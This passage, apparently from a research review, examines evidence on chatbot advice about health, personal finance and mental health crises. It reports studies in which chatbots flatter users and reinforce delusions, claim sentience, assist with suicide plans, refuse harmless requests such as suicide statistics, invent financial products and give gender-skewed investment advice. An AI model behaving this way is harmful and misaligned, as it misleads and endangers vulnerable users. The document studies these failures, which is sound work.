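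These findings are better evidence that serious errors occur than of how often. No doctor checked the scores, and the judge rated the risk in a reply, not what happened to the person. The judge's instructions also favoured caution by giving a recommendation to see a professional as an example of advice with almost no risk, so a model that referred everyone to a doctor would look very safe.

Scoring a conversation by its worst reply also makes long conversations look riskier. Suppose each reply has a 5% chance of a high-risk score. A two-reply conversation would then have a 10% chance of counting as high-risk, and a six-reply conversation would have a 26% chance.

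This partly explains why the figure is so much higher than the 0.09% in AISI's trial. AISI's figure counts individual replies, leaves out flagged replies that people judged to be false alarms, and covers careers and relationships as well as health. The two studies don't show that ChatGPT is over 200 times as dangerous in one group of countries as in Britain.

### What the user's history adds

When the judge saw the user's history, the share of conversations rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of those that had seemed safe were now rated high-risk. Ratings of fitness advice changed most. For example, one user was advised to lift heavy weights, which is reasonable advice for many people, but this user had mentioned an operation on the small intestine, after which straining could cause a hernia or an internal tear.

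That increase applies only to people who had already revealed something relevant to their health. The comparison covered 5,657 conversations from 427 such users, which were riskier than average even before the judge saw the history. Adding the 13 to 17 points to the overall rate of one in five would overstate the risk for everyone else.

The judge's instructions may also have caused some of the increase. They allowed it to take a point off for a very vulnerable user, which could turn a borderline 4 into a high-risk 3. But Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the judge's separate ratings of how likely and how severe harm would be had also risen, and 12.5–14.9% of conversations lost three points or more, which a one-point deduction can't explain. The effect of history is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

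It is also unclear how often ChatGPT could have used this information. The histories begin in December 2022, when ChatGPT had no memory of earlier conversations. A reply from that period may have been wrong for the person because the model had no access to details they had given in an earlier conversation.

### Did newer versions give safer advice?

The high-risk share rose with each main version of ChatGPT from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. It went from 10.9% to 28.9% in India and from 6.2% to 34.6% in Brazil. This is surprising, since the newer models have much more medical knowledge.

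Among 240 people who asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 about their health, the high-risk share rose from 19.0% to 27.8%, so a change in who was asking doesn't fully explain the increase. But people may bring more serious problems to a chatbot as they get used to it, and the researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of the model from the effect of time.

Newer models may also refuse less often, for example when asked to interpret a blood test, and hold longer conversations. Both would give them more chances to make mistakes, which would raise the measured risk under this scoring system even if each piece of advice were as good as before.

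The trend may already have ended. GPT-5.2, the newest version in the data, had a lower high-risk share than GPT-5.1 in every country. Its share was 13.8% in India, 10.0% in Nigeria, 23.7% in Pakistan and 29.7% in Brazil. These figures are less certain than the others because they come from only 30 to 282 conversations per country. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella claim only that risk did not decline as ChatGPT improved, and even that claim is better supported if limited to versions up to GPT-5.1.

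Only 754 of the 1,252 donors had any health conversations. The donors were mostly young online workers, so the results aren't national rates and provide little evidence about older people or people who struggle to read and write.

The study's most important limitation is that it has no comparison group, so it can't show whether these users would have received better advice from a relative, a pharmacist or a web search. Someone several hours from a clinic might be better off with a chatbot that is wrong fairly often than with no advice at all, or might be worse off if a confidently worded wrong answer delays the trip there.

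### Trials with newer models

Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* reports the trial closest to the Oxford one. The researchers enrolled 6,360 people between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned them to use either the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek or an ordinary search engine to diagnose written cases of common illnesses and decide what care each patient needed.

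The design improves on the Oxford trial in two ways. According to Syfrah's copy of the registry entry, participants first guess without help so that the researchers can see whether using DeepSeek led people to correct their mistakes or abandon right answers. The trial is also much larger. If the groups were equal in size, it would have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of about four percentage points.

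The researchers also planned to compare people using DeepSeek with DeepSeek alone and with doctors. If people using DeepSeek did nearly as well as DeepSeek alone, that would suggest the communication problem in the Oxford trial had shrunk. If both DeepSeek and its users improved on the Oxford results but the gap between them remained, better models would be helping people without solving the communication problem. The study still uses written cases, so neither result would show how well sick people describe their own symptoms.

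A more recent trial, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), involved people preparing for a medical appointment. It was offered to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health app. One group used a chatbot with minimal instructions, and two others used versions of an agent that guided them through the preparation. Clinicians rated the guided conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient, but rated medical safety as similarly high in all the groups.

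People who used the guided versions were more likely to say they felt prepared and knew what to ask. This is promising because a good list of symptoms and questions could help a doctor even if the chatbot's diagnosis were wrong. But the survey came immediately after the chatbot conversation, so it couldn't show whether people asked those questions or received better care. Because every group used a chatbot, the trial also can't show whether using one was better than writing a list on paper.

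The wider research has a similar limit, because most of it concerns what people intended to do, and researchers rarely observed whether they followed a chatbot's advice or sought care. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published studies, found ten on assessing symptoms and managing one's own care. In the experiments it describes, people said they were less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a doctor's.

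## How good is chatbot advice about money, and what do people do with it?

Chatbots now give fairly sensible general advice about saving and investing. Simulated people who followed it for decades built up much larger savings than most real people have. Chatbots are less reliable on details such as tax allowances and current savings rates. There is little evidence about how people's finances change after they ask for advice.

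### Simulating a lifetime of advice

Retirement advice can take forty years to prove right or wrong, which is too long for a trial, so Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) simulated those years in *AI Financial Advice*. They asked 1,000 US adults on Prolific to write three messages to a chatbot: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year, and one asking how to invest. They removed answers that were vague or seemed to be written by AI, which left messages from 952 people. The messages averaged 27 to 43 words, and only a third of the financial descriptions included a dollar amount.

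The researchers then created 1,000 simulated people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. They get pay rises, lose jobs, pay tax, and gain or lose money on investments at rates based on American data. Each year, every simulated person sends GPT-5.2 the messages of a real person of similar age, income and employment, with the numbers changed to fit. GPT-5.2 answers in up to 200 words, and a smaller model converts the answer into amounts to spend and invest.

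In one example, a simulated 26-year-old earns $68,810 and has $24,380 saved. The simulation pairs them with messages from a real 25-year-old who finds it hard to justify spending money. GPT-5.2 suggests an emergency fund, automatic investment of 15–25% of pay, and a separate account for fun. The smaller model translates this advice into spending $44,378 that year and saving $17,845, of which $12,445 goes into stock funds. The simulation then draws the year's investment returns and a new salary, and the process repeats at age 27.

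The team compared the results with life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how people should manage money over a lifetime. Under this theory, people should save during their working years so that their spending needn't fall in retirement, keep a reserve for emergencies, and buy funds that hold many companies' shares. They should also move out of stocks later in life, because a 64-year-old has far fewer years of wages left to make up a loss than a young person does.

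| | What the respondents did | Following GPT-5.2 every year |
|---|---|---|
| Own any stocks | About two-thirds | Nearly everyone |
| Average share of savings in stocks | About 30% | About 65% |
| Change in that share with age | Flat, or rising until 55 | Falling after about 45 |
| Have less than $10,000 | More than 20% in every age group | Almost nobody after 30 |

Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results. They could have been worse, since a chatbot trained to please people might have encouraged whatever those people were already doing.

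Much of the improvement depends on people following the advice exactly for decades. When the researchers applied one year's advice to the respondents' actual finances, the proportion owning stocks rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points, and the average share of savings in stocks rose by about 5 points. The simulation also doesn't allow borrowing, although "debt" was one of the most prominent words in the real messages. It can't show whether chatbots give good advice to someone behind on a credit card.

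### Where the advice fell short

When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2 advised them to cut their spending by about as much. Under life-cycle theory, they should draw on their savings, which were usually large enough. GPT-5.2 was also too cautious about withdrawing savings in retirement. Over 98% of the time, it recommended withdrawing no more than 4% a year, in line with a popular rule of thumb. The optimal withdrawal in the economists' model was almost always higher.

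Choukhmane and colleagues calculated how patient someone would have to be to choose to save this much. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, β, the weight a person gives to well-being next year compared with this year. Well-being t years from now gets a weight of βᵗ, so a β below 1 means the future counts for less. The advice implied a β of 1.034, which means caring almost four times as much about well-being in 40 years as about well-being today (1.034⁴⁰ ≈ 3.8).

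Few people are like that, but the caution may still be useful. The researchers suggest a high savings target could help people who always save less than they are told to. Real retirees may also live past 90 or want to leave money to their children, which the simulation doesn't account for.

GPT-5.2 also rarely told people to rebalance, or restore their intended mix of investments after prices change. Suppose a woman wants 60% of her savings in stocks, and has $60,000 in stocks and $40,000 in bonds. If the stocks rise by half, she has $90,000 in stocks out of $130,000, or 69%. To get back to 60%, she would need to move $12,000 into bonds. GPT-5.2 would typically advise her only on where to put new savings, so she would gradually take on more risk than she chose.

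Some of these faults came from the way people asked. The researchers also tried a prompt that gave the person's full finances and told GPT-5.2 to act as a professional trained in life-cycle planning. The advice on job loss and retirement improved, and the implied β fell to 0.990, but the rebalancing problem remained. Adding the full finances to people's own messages had made little difference, so the improvement probably came from the other instructions. If so, a company could add such instructions to its chatbot so that users don't have to write them.

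### Who gets which advice

The team also ran the simulation using messages from one group of people at a time, with the same job losses and market returns for each group.

| Messages written by | Compared with | Average wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong | People who got them all right | $46,000 lower | Less in stocks |
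| People who hadn't recently used AI for financial advice | People who had | $100,000 lower | Less saving |
| Women | Men | $60,000 lower | Less in stocks |

Advice that leads to lower wealth in the simulation isn't necessarily worse. People who hold more stocks end up richer on average because they take more risk, but that risk wouldn't suit someone who would panic and sell in a crash. Women's messages more often mentioned debt and safe places to keep money, so some of them may have wanted safer advice.

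To find out whether GPT-5.2 also treated men and women differently when they asked the same thing, the researchers took messages that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. Their estimates imply these differences in the recommended share of savings in diversified stock funds, in percentage points:

| | Labelled as a man | Labelled as a woman |
|---|---|---|
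| Written by a man | 0 (baseline) | −0.54 |
| Written by a woman | −0.96 | −1.50 |

About two-thirds of the 1.5-point gap came from what people wrote, and a third from the label. Vereckey applies this split to the lifetime wealth gap in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, but the experiment measured only one year's advice at a time. The label's effect could come from a stereotype or from a guess about how much risk women prefer to take. Either way, a woman reading the answer wouldn't know that her gender had affected it.

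Labels giving the person's race made no clear difference to GPT-5.2's advice, but they may affect other models. Prof G Media describes another study in which researchers asked seven chatbots to advise the same household, changing only the race and gender of its head. DeepSeek halved the share of stocks it recommended when the family was Black.

Chance affects any one answer more than gender does. When Choukhmane and colleagues ran the same messages five times, the recommended share in stocks typically varied by 6.5 percentage points (the standard deviation). Random differences tend to even out over a lifetime of questions, but a small difference that always goes in the same direction adds up.

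### Tests of the facts

The simulation tested the general direction of the advice, but generally sound advice can still contain a costly mistake. In September 2025, the British consumer group Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools. One question was how to invest an annual ISA allowance of £25,000, when the most a person could put into these tax-free savings accounts each year was £20,000. ChatGPT, whose default model was then GPT-5, and Microsoft's Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led someone to break tax rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it, according to Which?'s account of the worst answers.

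When the testers asked about tax codes and refunds, ChatGPT and Perplexity listed paid refund companies alongside the free government service. These companies often charge high fees, and Which? had seen reports that some had submitted fraudulent claims. Ordinary search engines have a similar problem with advertisements.

Rowe's *Can AI replace financial advice?* discusses a second Which? test, from July 2026, which covered only personal finance. A journalist put 15 common questions to five tools, and specialists in subjects such as pensions and savings marked the answers. Accuracy scores ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. Answers could earn partial marks, so ChatGPT's score doesn't mean it got 42% of the questions wrong.

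The tools did well on questions with stable answers, such as how much the state pension is worth. They did badly when asked for the best current savings rates, and recommended some products that didn't exist. On mortgages, most of them asked about the person's income and deposit before going into detail, whereas the medical chatbots often didn't ask for background information first.

The chatbots also tended to assume that the user was American. The journalist asked about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions, deliberately without mentioning the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini replied that insurers look back 60 to 180 days, but UK insurers generally want to know about at least the past two to five years. A British traveller who relied on that answer might fail to declare an illness, and the insurer could then refuse a claim.

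The companies that responded said they got different answers to the same questions, which is quite possible. The test had only 15 questions, so it can't show how often ordinary users run into these mistakes.

Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) reports a much more alarming figure from Saturn, a financial technology firm that tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok. That figure depends on which questions Saturn chose and how strictly it marked the answers, and the firm may benefit from a high one. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) gives the same 57%, so the two articles shouldn't count as separate evidence.

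### Do people act on the advice?

AISI's trial, in which three-quarters of people said they had followed GPT-4o's personal advice, didn't cover money. The best figures on money come from *AI Consumer Research*, a survey of 5,026 people with bank accounts that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) commissioned in April 2026. It found that 16% used AI for at least one task such as budgeting or reviewing investments. In Choukhmane and colleagues' survey, 48% had used AI for financial advice or information in the past three months, but people who answer online surveys for money probably use it more than most.

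In the FCA survey, 17% of people who had recently shopped for or used a financial product had used AI to help. Use was highest among the few who had looked for debt advice, at nearly half. For six common products, including credit cards, car insurance and investments, the survey also asked what people did with the AI's advice. Depending on the product, 62–80% compared it with other information, 14–25% followed its suggestion, and 2–6% ignored it.

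These rates of following advice are lower than AISI's, but people could pick more than one answer, and someone who checked a chatbot's suggestion on a comparison website and then took it may have ticked only the box for comparing. The survey is therefore better evidence that people check the advice than that they reject it.

Checking helps only if people can recognise bad advice. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, tested this in a laboratory. Participants made better investment decisions with a chatbot that tailored its advice to them, as long as it had accurate information about their preferences. But they couldn't tell this chatbot from one that gave everyone the same advice.

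Choukhmane and colleagues cite some early evidence from real investors, a 2026 study by Moss, Wegner and Zechman that used data from an AI-powered investment adviser. Investors acted on the adviser's recommendations, and those who intervened more got worse returns for the risk they took. Intervening may have worsened their returns, or they may have intervened because their investments were already doing badly.

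None of this shows whether asking a chatbot about money leaves people better off. Neither does the investment task in Google DeepMind's manipulation trial, where the model argued for a particular fund. Finding out would take a randomised trial that followed people's savings and debts for at least a year.

### Why money differs from health

Bad financial advice can take much longer to discover than bad medical advice. Someone with an upset stomach usually knows within days whether they are getting better, but a retired man who spends too little may never find out he could have afforded more. Luck also hides mistakes. A woman who put all her savings into one company and doubled her money would probably think she had been well advised.

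Companies also have more to gain from what the chatbot recommends. GPT-5.2 often named products that people hadn't asked about, and products from the investment company Vanguard appeared in 7% of its answers. De Silva considers such recommendations reasonable, but told Blumberg for *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (2026) that AI developers may have an incentive to get people to buy certain products. Human advisers also have conflicts of interest, but regulators already have rules for them.

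The rules on financial advice assume a licensed adviser who owes the client a duty of care and has insurance against mistakes, as PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) explains. A chatbot can recommend the same pension in the same words, but its user gets none of this protection. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, the regulator doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots because they weren't set up to give financial advice. A tool that a company offers specifically to give financial advice would probably need to follow the rules.

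This boundary depends on the tool's purpose, but users see only the answer. Gareth Fatchett, of FS Legal Solicitors, disputes the FCA's position in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), but accepts that there are legal complications. In July 2026, a review led by the FCA's Sheldon Mills recommended that the regulator consider within three to six months whether to cover general-purpose models, according to Scottish Financial News' *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers*. By 19 October, the FCA was urging AI providers to make the limits of their guidance clearer, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits*.

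Many people don't know what protections they have when a chatbot gives them financial advice. In the April survey, only 40% of people knew they would have no formal way to seek redress if a general-purpose chatbot gave them bad investment advice. Among those who used AI for their finances, 41% wrongly thought they could complain to the firm or the financial ombudsman. In a July survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned or were considering investments, 44% believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated.

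Finally, people's financial decisions can affect the value of other people's investments. When people's messages mentioned worries such as inflation or recession, GPT-5.2 recommended holding about 2 percentage points less in stocks. That hardly matters for one household, but if bad news led ten million households with $50,000 each to ask for advice and follow it, together they would hold $10 billion less in stocks, which could push prices down. Prices might fall almost as much if people used different chatbots, since the three models in the study gave similar advice. The simulation can't show how large the effect would be, because its stock prices don't respond to what the simulated people do. GPT-5.2's failure to rebalance may reduce the effect, because it seldom tells people to sell what they already own.

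## What happens when a user is in a mental health crisis?

The best general-purpose chatbots now respond fairly safely to most simulated suicidal crises, while popular companion apps often make them worse. Even good models become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. Nobody knows how often chatbots cause crises or help people through them.

A crisis can mean suicidal thoughts, or acute distress after a breakup or a death in the family, for example. It can also mean psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality, or mania, a state of extreme energy in which people may hardly sleep. Psychosis often involves delusions, which are false beliefs that people hold on to despite clear evidence against them.

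### How common are these conversations?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show possible signs of a crisis in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
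| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people belong in more than one row. The suicide figure for users, 1.2 million, includes only people who showed explicit signs, so it leaves out those who only hinted at suicide. The figure for messages includes both explicit and implicit signs.

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, had outside clinicians review them, and used a system that flags matching conversations. As with AISI's filter for harmful advice, many of the flags may be false alarms. The system will also miss people who use euphemisms or never mention how they feel. OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates that may change substantially, and warns that later measurements may not be comparable with them.

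The estimates don't show that ChatGPT caused any of these crises, because they include no comparison with people who don't use it. Many users were surely in trouble before they opened the app. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao et al., 2026) reports that in a 2024 survey of over 80,000 US students, 11% had considered suicide in the past year. A rise in OpenAI's figures might only mean that more people in crisis had started confiding in ChatGPT.

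### Early tests and indirect signs

Early tests mostly graded single replies. In 2025, McBain and colleagues asked chatbots questions about suicide that ranged from harmless to dangerous. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer, describes odd mismatches between how risky a question was and how cautiously chatbots answered it. Gemini wouldn't directly answer how many people die by suicide in the United States each year, and ChatGPT declined to suggest online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. Yet chatbots sometimes directly answered questions about how lethal different methods are.

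Refusing to talk about suicide isn't necessarily safe. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that discussing suicidal thoughts can benefit patients if done with care for their circumstances. It also cites a 2025 study by the same lead author, Jared Moore, in which chatbots expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and encouraged delusional thinking.

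Single questions also leave out people who never state the danger. If a woman whose partner left her last week writes that she plans to kill herself, almost any current model will recognise the risk. But she might write instead that everyone will be better off soon, and ask how to find a new home for her dog. She may be planning suicide or a move abroad, so a good reply would ask her which.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) includes a test of conversations with simulated teenagers, who reveal a risk directly, hint at it, put it into a role-play, or let it emerge over several messages.

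A chatbot can respond well to explicit signs of self-harm and still be unsuitable for emotional support. Common Sense Media (2026), an American child-safety group, tested Claude using accounts for 13- to 17-year-olds. When testers signalled self-harm, Claude offered crisis resources and kept to that response even if they pushed back or changed the subject. But the group recommended that teenagers not use Claude for emotional support, because it couldn't reliably judge when to inform, when to listen and when to refer someone elsewhere. In October 2026 the group called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

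### Simulated suicidal crises in 2026

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of companion apps with general assistants. The team, mostly from a Singapore government agency, had a language model play six people in crisis, including teenagers and an elderly widow. Most of the characters had been through a relationship breakdown. They had suicidal thoughts in all 960 conversations and a suicide plan in half of them.

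Each conversation lasted 20 turns. GPT-5.4 then checked every reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating harmful beliefs, drawing the person away from other people, or helping with the plan.

| System | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Character.AI (three characters) | 85.0–92.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
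| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The character presented as a therapist was the worst of the three Character.AI characters. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were much safer, but each behaved harmfully at least once in nearly half of its conversations.

GPT-5.5 did better when the danger was explicit. It showed five or more harmful behaviours in 23.3% of conversations when the person had no plan, and in 10.0% when they had one. Grok and Replika did worse when the person had a plan. Grok's share rose from 65% to 100%, and Replika's average number of harmful behaviours per conversation rose from 6 to 18.

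A chatbot can recognise a crisis and still respond unsafely. Grok fully recognised the risk in 85% of conversations, but about the same share of conversations contained five or more harmful behaviours. Companion apps often responded without judgement to people who had no plan yet, but their coverage of crisis referrals was 5.4%, compared with 82.9% for the general assistants.

The large gap between the best and worst systems is more reliable than the exact percentages. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but Liao and colleagues do not report checking GPT-5.4's labels against human ones. Only four of the six accepted the original definition of substituting for professional care, the behaviour that increased most in companion apps once the person had a plan. The judge, an OpenAI model, was also grading another OpenAI model.

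### Why long conversations are harder

Twenty turns is short compared with some real conversations, which run to thousands of messages. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) therefore replayed real chats from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. It gave each model part of a conversation, ending with one of the person's messages, and scored the model's next reply.

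When the person expressed suicidal thoughts, replies failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time. Adding the previous 350 messages from the conversation raised this to 41.1%. Those messages often contained bad replies that a model might imitate, but this didn't fully explain the increase. After allowing for it, another 100 messages still made replies about 4 percentage points more likely to contain delusional content and about 4 points less likely to discourage harm.

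OpenAI reported in 2025 that its latest models were over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. That finding and the results from the replayed chats can both be right. OpenAI's published example concerned people asking for instructions for self-harm, and withholding instructions is probably easier than talking someone out of self-harm. In the replayed chats, GPT-5.4 facilitated harm in under 1% of the relevant replies, but discouraged it in only 63.2%.

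Newer models weren't always better. Delusional content, such as a claim to be conscious, appeared in 32.3% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies, 50.3% of GPT-4o's and 15.6% of GPT-5.4's. The figure for the original chats was 86.2%, but Moore and colleagues had picked those passages because the chatbot behaved badly in them. GPT-4o's score on the same passages is therefore a fairer baseline for judging newer models.

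A different test shows how late a model may notice that something is wrong. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of an imagined month. The sender was a stressed, isolated man who wasn't sleeping and who grew increasingly suspicious of technology, including the chatbot. Four psychology students rated when each model began to treat the situation as a possible mental health problem:

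| Model | First day it raised a mental health problem | Days on which it advised the man to limit or stop chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 28 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Never | 0 |

GPT-5.1 Instant recognised the problem fairly early and offered plenty of support, but never suggested the man take a break from talking to it. Sterna and colleagues consider this a failure to protect him. They also criticise Claude Haiku 4.5 for treating his experiences as an illness too soon. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation on day 30 instead of answering, which could leave a frightened person with nobody to talk to.

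The right balance is hard to determine from this test, because the man's messages were the same whatever the model replied. The test also used only one conversation per model, so another script might have produced a different ranking of the models.

### How a chatbot might strengthen a delusion

The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which a person mentions an odd idea, the chatbot agrees, the person becomes more confident, and the next message goes further. The chatbot's validation could keep the loop going, as could its memory of what it has already written and the person's isolation from anyone who might disagree.

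Chatbots validate users partly because companies train them on people's ratings, and people tend to give higher ratings to replies they agree with. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses simulations to argue that this validation can mislead even someone who weighs evidence perfectly by the rules of probability.

A simpler example shows how agreement can mislead. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that he has made a great discovery in physics. He shows it to an expert who is four times as likely to praise a real discovery as a mistake. The expert's praise multiplies his odds by four, from 1:9 to 4:9, or a probability of about 31%. If three such experts independently praised it, he could reasonably be 88% sure. A chatbot that praises everything gives him no evidence, but if he trusts it as he would the experts, three compliments will also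 make him 88% sure.

The chatbot's own earlier messages may matter even more than its agreement with the user. A language model writes each reply using the conversation so far, so once it has endorsed a delusion, that endorsement becomes part of what it builds on. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, studied this in 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not. The researchers then estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of another one, and how quickly the effect faded:

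| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life, in turns | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on person | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Person on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The strengths are in log-odds, so an accumulated influence of 1.09 roughly triples the odds of a delusional message (e^1.09 ≈ 3). People strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but this effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's earlier messages had a weaker initial effect on its later ones, but that effect lasted longer and built up. Chatbots also endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gave the chatbots' influence on their own later messages more chances to accumulate.

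If this is right, making a chatbot less agreeable would solve only part of the problem. The chatbot would also need to detect when its earlier replies were wrong and respond differently. Features that carry memories into new conversations could make that harder, though the replay test didn't cover them.

Isolation is the least studied part of the loop, and a transcript seldom shows whether a friend had noticed that something was wrong. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) proposes that people move from ordinary use to looking for hidden patterns, and then to fixed beliefs, with the chatbot as their only confidant. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues analysed, soon after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Romantic messages also predicted that the conversation would go on more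 than twice as long, perhaps because the romance kept people talking or because people who were already attached talked more.

A less worrying explanation is that a person who is becoming psychotic might follow the same course whatever the chatbot wrote. People have long had delusions about the technology of their time, including radio and television, without the technology necessarily causing them. Mehta and colleagues found that a model in which the chatbot influenced the person fitted the data much better than one in which it didn't. This is some evidence against that explanation, but something outside the transcript could still have driven the delusion. Flatly contradicting a delusion often doesn't work, so it isn't obvious that a more sceptical chatbot would have changed the outcome.

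*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses "AI-associated psychosis" instead of the popular "AI psychosis" because the longer term doesn't assume a cause. Moore and colleagues write about "AI delusions" because delusions are a symptom, and many people who have them haven't been diagnosed with psychosis.

### Individual cases

In one of the earliest known cases, British police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail in 2021 over a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Chail believed he was a Sith assassin, a kind of villain from *Star Wars*. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes how his chatbot girlfriend, Sarai, affirmed this belief and told him she was impressed. An assessment after his arrest found that he had psychosis. The messages show that the chatbot encouraged him, but they don't show whether he would have given up the plan without that encouragement.

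A chatbot may also do harm when a user tells it about a crisis and tells no one else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who died after confiding her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot. She hadn't told her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Even if every reply had been kind and sensible, the people who could have come to her house still wouldn't have known. Without the chatbot, though, she might have told nobody at all.

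Full chat logs give a better picture than news reports, which usually quote the worst messages. Moore and colleagues collected logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm, or from their families. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. In 69 messages, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Most chats with a known model used GPT-4o, so these rates don't describe current models.

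Larger collections of cases contain less detail. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spirals by early 2026. A review of psychiatrists' notes, which Moore and colleagues cite, found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Such notes are useful because the patients didn't volunteer for a study of chatbot harm, but what the notes contain depends on whether the psychiatrist asked about chatbots and wrote down the answer.

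None of these collections can show how common such harm is. Some tragedies will also follow chatbot use by coincidence. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users die by suicide each year, which is close to the worldwide rate. About 1,500 would die every week even if the chatbot had no effect, and some would have mentioned their plans to it. Individual cases are still useful because they show what a chatbot wrote, and a company can fix a dangerous reply without knowing whether it changed the outcome.

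### Evidence that chatbots help

The best evidence of benefit comes from chatbots designed for mental health. In a randomised trial that Moore and colleagues cite, US adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a therapy chatbot, and their symptoms improved significantly more than those of people on a waiting list. This suggests the chatbot was better than nothing, a realistic comparison for someone who can't get therapy. It doesn't show that the chatbot was as good as a therapist, or how much of the improvement came from expecting to feel better.

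A trial of a more general well-being app had mixed results. Cachia and colleagues randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges to use the app Flourish for six weeks or to carry on as usual. Flourish combines a chatbot with exercises, many of which encourage people to contact others. By the end, the app users' positive mood was 0.33 standard deviations higher than the control group's. Loneliness fell in both groups, but faster among the app users. The app had no clear effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

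Several of the improvements were barely statistically significant, and the researchers measured many outcomes, so some may be due to chance. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third owns shares in it. The participants were ordinary students, so the trial provides little evidence about people in crisis.

Many users do feel helped, and a person who can't sleep at three in the morning may sometimes be better off with a chatbot than alone. When students described using Flourish, 58% of their answers mentioned better well-being. Anthropic's study of ordinary Claude conversations found that people's messages typically became more positive as they discussed personal problems. But a better mood at the end of a chat may not last until morning, and someone who gives up in despair may just stop typing, so their messages may not show it.

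### Why there are almost no trials in acute crisis

Mehta and colleagues say an experiment would be the best way to find out whether chatbots fuel delusions, but they rule it out as unethical because it would mean deliberately provoking long delusional episodes. Testing whether a carefully designed chatbot helps suicidal people would be easier to justify, particularly if everyone in the trial also received normal care. It would still be difficult, because some people in acute crisis can't give informed consent, and researchers would have to step in when someone was in danger, which would hide some of the differences between the groups.

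Such a trial would also have to be large. If 2% of people in crisis attempt suicide within a month, and a good chatbot could halve this to 1%, a trial would need about 3,100 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

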